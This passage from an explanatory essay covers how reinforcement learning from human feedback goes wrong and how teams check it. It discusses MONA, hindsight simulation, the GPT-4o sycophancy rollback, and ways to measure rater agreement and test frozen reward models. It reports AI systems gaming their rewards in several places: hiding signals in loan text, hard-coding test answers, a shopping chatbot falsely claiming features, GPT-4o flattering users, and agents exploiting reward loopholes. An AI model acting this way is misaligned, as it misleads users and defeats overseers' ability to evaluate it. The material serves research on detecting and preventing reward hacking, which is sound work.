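In an interview with MONA researcher David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan questioned how much of the programming result was due to MONA. He argued that if the rater rewards only correctness, trivial tests should earn as much as thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage them. Lindner answered that the model would not write trivial tests by default, and that the rating model probably also gave thorough tests higher ratings without being told to. He thought this was realistic, since a person would find ten near-identical tests odd. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone, so Filan's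 doubt remains unresolved for that task.

The method works only if approval stays a prediction. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text. The hidden signals came back, because text that steered the copy towards the profitable answer now earned more approval. Even a pure prediction can go wrong if the rater misjudges what will follow. Filan raised an example from Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and a reader approves because they expect to enjoy the rest, not realising it would be propaganda.

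### What the method gives up, and how long a step should be

A MONA agent will almost always collect less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In Go, giving up such strategies would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense when a surprising strategy is as likely to exploit an error in the reward as to be a real discovery. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised closer monitoring first.

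The method also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long code. A step should therefore be no longer than the rater can judge accurately.

This rule is hard to follow for a language-model agent that works for hours. Suppose a run lasts six hours and contains 1,500 actions, such as opening a file or running a program. Judging only the finished work gives one label for all 1,500 actions. Judging every action at 20 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Dividing the run into 30 stages and reviewing each for five minutes would take two and a half hours, but each stage would contain 50 actions, and the agent could set up a hack at the start of a stage and profit from it before the review. Lindner also said in the interview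 that ten steps give an agent far more ways to mislead a rater than one step does.

A designer can also combine the two kinds of foresight by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead and relying on approval for everything beyond that. In the grid task, planning further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the camera trick more common.

### Showing the rater what happened next

The opposite approach is to make the rater predict less. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that predictions are dangerous when the agent can influence them. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's qualities leads the customer to expect a good result and rate the conversation highly before finding out what the product is really like.

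In one experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. The customer's real benefit was −1 if the product lacked a feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8. When the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none of the three did.

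In the alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees this before answering. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Chatbots trained this way ended with a positive real benefit, and satisfaction also rose. Most of the ratings came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues also found improvements in both measures in a study with people. The outcomes were simple, mainly whether a product met a stated need, so they were much easier to simulate than the outcomes of, say, medical or career advice would be.

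In MONA, by contrast, approval based on outcomes brought the hack back. The two results differ in how far the outcome could be trusted. The shopping outcome was what the customer wanted, while the loan outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers had ruled out. Showing raters the outcome helps if it is a good measure and the raters' expectations are easy to manipulate. If the measure is faulty, a sceptical prediction is safer. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shopping study and still prefer foresight for future, more capable systems, with other methods for handling flattery and similar one-step hacks.

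### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

A well-known case of approval in the moment going wrong occurred in a commercial product, ChatGPT, where users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

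OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

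A small calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs are worth 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest reply wins until w reaches about 0.29, after which the flattering one wins. The main signal still scores the honest reply higher, but it no longer determines the result. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

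The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. The results were good, as one would expect from a model trained to earn this kind of approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reaction.

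OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier the same week, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply. If a user is angry at a friend, a reply that takes their side may get a thumbs-up that evening even if it harms the friendship. Repeated over weeks, such replies could also change what the user expects from the model, which no single rating would show.

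OpenAI wrote both accounts. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, so the case doesn't show how much came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The case is better evidence about testing, because OpenAI acknowledges that short-term ratings were favourable for a model it withdrew within days.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in future. This raises the same difficulty as the two-minute clip, on a larger scale. Someone who sends ten messages a day receives about 300 replies in a month, and responsibility for a rating at the end of the month would have to be divided among those replies and everything else that happened to the person in that time.

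## Checking what the feedback has taught

As the GPT-4o case shows, a useful check needs evidence not already used in training. A team training an agent on a ball-and-paddle game can test its raters beforehand, watch the agent during training, and afterwards see whether a second agent can learn from the same reward.

### Instructions and practice questions

Written instructions should cover the mistakes raters are likely to make. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, told contractors, as in 2017, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In Pong and the brick-breaking game Breakout, raters still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, raters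 punished deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In all three games, agents trained on a program's labels did clearly better than those trained on human labels.

For the example game, the instructions could say that winning a point is better than any number of safe returns. A few practice pairs with known answers would show whether the rater has understood. If someone prefers a long exchange to a winning shot, the team can correct this before it affects any labels. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, note that guidelines generally improve labels, but the first examples can anchor later answers. The practice pairs should therefore include ordinary rallies as well as spectacular ones.

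### Asking the same question twice

The next check is to show each rater some pairs a second time. If a rater gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time, and there are no ties, then

chance of giving the same answer twice = (1 − e)² + e²

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their raters' labels. At those rates, a rater who judged the same clips twice would give the same answer 90.5% to 82% of the time. Much lower agreement means the rater is careless or the clips are too hard to judge.

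At 900 comparisons an hour, 50 repeats take just over three minutes. With only 50 repeats, a rater whose true self-agreement is 90% could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98%, so only a score below about 80% is a clear warning.

The second showing should come much later, when the rater has forgotten the first, and with the clips on opposite sides of the screen. Someone who presses the same key every time will then contradict themselves on every repeated pair instead of appearing perfectly consistent. Repeats can also reveal fatigue, if self-agreement falls towards the end of the session. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in raters who train learning agents.

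### Agreement between raters

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. This might happen, for example, if they both label the same 100 pairs of clips and most of the clips show uneventful play.

| | Rater B: first clip | Rater B: second clip | Rater B: tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: first clip | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater A: second clip | 3 | 4 | 3 |
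| Rater A: tie | 3 | 3 | 74 |

They agree on 4 + 4 + 74 = 82 pairs, which looks good. But each rater chooses the first clip 10% of the time, the second 10% and a tie 80%. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² = 66% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.47

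A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters here agreed mostly on which pairs were ties. On the 14 pairs where both picked a winner, they picked the same one only 8 times, hardly better than a coin toss. The agent would learn which shots to play from the labels on those pairs.

It helps to compare this result with how often each rater repeats their own answers. If two raters wanted the same thing and differed only because of independent mistakes, made at the same rate, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. If each repeats 90% of their own answers but they agree with each other on only 70%, they probably want different things or have read the instructions differently. Collecting more labels won't resolve this, so the team has to decide which behaviour it wants.

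Disagreement does not always mean that the raters did bad work. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study by Ziegler and others in which the researchers agreed with hired raters on 38% of answers in one task and 46% in another. Even the researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small sample.

Raters can also agree and all be wrong. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, raters could not judge depth from flat video, so the learned reward did not match the intended behaviour. Showing raters another camera angle would help more in that case than adding more raters.

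### Training raters to fit the algorithm

A consistent rater may still answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes, for example by judging the agent's decisions (regret) when the algorithm adds up rewards (partial return). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried to change the raters instead of the algorithm, testing three interventions in the delivery game with the van.

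The first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. The second taught raters to work out one of these quantities, using practice pairs and corrections. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

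The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule, in the control group and after the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then rate a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

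Showing raters the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the team is trying to learn. Training raters is practical and had a large effect for partial return. Training on regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Raters in that group found it harder to focus and thought they were worse at working out the quantity. Rewording the question takes no extra effort, but it helped only for partial return.

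The display test had about 40 people per group, and the others had only nine or ten. The significance tests treat hundreds of individual answers as independent, so one or two unusual raters could have influenced the results more than the tests account for.

In most conditions, the changed answers also led to near-optimal driving more often. The exception was in the original game, where agents trained on labels from people taught partial return did worse than agents trained on the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the reward undetermined no matter how carefully people follow the rule.

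One objection is that this changes the answers the team wanted to measure. The researchers reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the outcome because they had taught everyone the game's reward, but nobody could run that check for attractive rallies. Their own survey partly supports the objection. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, raters averaged 6.3 out of 7 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return.

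No question is completely neutral, though, and even the control group's answers leaned towards regret. Teaching raters seems reasonable when it clarifies what to report, but riskier when it tells them to ignore something they care about. A team could check for this problem by asking untrained people to compare the finished agents. Agreement between trained raters would not be enough, because they would agree more even if the rule they were taught were wrong.

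### Watching the agent as it learns

Once training starts, predicted reward is a poor measure of success because the agent is learning to increase it. For example, after Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting comparisons in a 2017 Pong experiment, the agent failed by learning to prolong rallies.

Suppose the early clips show the agent losing many points and winning almost none, so the reward model learns to give −1 for a lost point and 0 for a won one. An agent that loses 0–21 gets −21 and an agent that wins 21–10 gets −10, but one that keeps the first rally going forever gets 0. The predicted reward would rise to its maximum while the agent stopped trying to win.

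Someone watching a whole game would notice this quickly, but someone who saw only 1.7-second clips might not, because each clip would show a competent return. The team should watch some complete games as well as the clips it labels, and pick those games at random, since the software may have chosen the labelled clips for being unusual.

The remedy is to keep labelling the agent's newer play without long delays. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play. In other runs, a program stood in for people and labelled clips after every 100,000 steps.

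A team can detect stale labels by testing the reward model on each new batch before training on that batch. If the model correctly predicts 85% of older labels kept out of its training but only 60% of the new ones, the agent is probably playing in a way the model has not learned to judge. A sudden drop in accuracy is a good reason to collect more labels, although high accuracy proves little, as Rahtz found.

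Even while labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score fall temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many mistakes. Raters could correct this by marking the new behaviour down once it became common. Repetitive behaviour is another warning sign. In games that required exploration, the rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which trapped the agent in useless repetition instead of encouraging it to explore.

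The predicted reward can also fall when nothing is wrong. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps so that its rewards averaged zero over the labelled clips. As clips of better play are added, the same rally gets a lower predicted reward. To compare an agent's current and earlier play, the team should score recordings of both with the same version of the reward model.

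### Training a new agent from scratch

After training, the team can freeze the reward model and use it to train a new agent that starts with random behaviour. If the reward model describes the task correctly, the new agent should learn the task too.

Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. The new agents found loopholes in the frozen reward, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed. The frozen model did not do significantly better than one that was still learning in any of the nine games. Lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen rewards, which suggests that the continuing labels had been closing the loopholes as agents found them.

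In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program supplied 2,000 comparisons in each run, while the original agent's total practice varied between 1 million and 8 million steps. They did ten runs for each amount of practice, then trained five new agents on each run's frozen reward. The new agents performed worse when the original agent had practiced more, even though the extra practice improved the original agent.

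The researchers suspect that the labels caused the problem. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running and few showed how to get there from bad running. A new agent starts out running badly. In the example game, a reward model trained mostly on skilled rallies might distinguish a good attack from a poor one but not reward a beginner for moving towards the ball. The original agent avoided this difficulty because it learned the basics from earlier versions of the reward model.

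Training only on the latest 3,000 labels, as in the 2017 Atari runs, may therefore make a reward model forget what a beginner needs.

A second experiment, in a grid world with two rooms, produced a different fault. The original agents stayed in the rewarding room, so the reward model learned little about the other one and sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because a mistake in one model rarely appeared in all five. The original agents performed about the same with one model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

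Both tasks were simple, and the researchers warn that averaging models or limiting practice may not help in harder ones. In another small grid world, extra practice did not make the new agents noticeably worse.

If the reward model fails this test, a team that only needs the original agent for the same game can still keep it and discard the model. But the team can't assume that the reward would work for a more capable agent, which was one of the reasons for learning a reward separately.

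When the task has no score, raters can compare clips from the original and new agents without knowing which is which. If the two are equally good, raters should prefer the original in about 40 to 60 of 100 comparisons, so 75 would be a clear failure. Several new agents are necessary because training can fail even with a good reward. If one of five fails, unstable training is a likely explanation, but if all five find the same loophole, the reward is almost certainly at fault.

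### What simulated raters leave out

Many of these studies used a program as the rater, which is cheap and makes experiments easy to repeat. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such a program does not reproduce human raters' fatigue, distraction, delays, misunderstandings of the task or disagreements with each other.

Problems with human labelling can affect training. When one contractor in the 2017 experiments strayed from the usual labelling schedule, the Hopper robot's progress became irregular. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels were better than labels generated by a program in only one of their games, the shooter BeamRider, and clearly worse in three.

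Some researchers make the program more realistic by adding random mistakes. In tests by Ibarz and colleagues, mistake rates like those of their human raters did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. But random mistakes are easier to overcome than a misunderstanding. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, the better shot still wins most comparisons, and more labels make the ranking clearer. If a rater always prefers a returned ball to a won point, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong goal.

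Simulated raters therefore weaken three kinds of published result in particular:

- Claims that a method needs fewer labels. A method may save labels by choosing pairs that people find slow or confusing, while a program answers every pair instantly. A fair comparison would measure human time.
- Claims that one form of feedback is better than another, if a program supplied perfect answers, as in the main tests of R4.
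- Claims that a method tolerates poor feedback, if the only errors were random.

Demonstrations of failure are stronger evidence. The Pong and HalfCheetah agents went wrong even though their labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so careful raters alone would not rule out the same problems. These experiments can't show how often the failures would occur with human raters. People might make them worse or, as in Enduro, provide useful guidance that the program doesn't.
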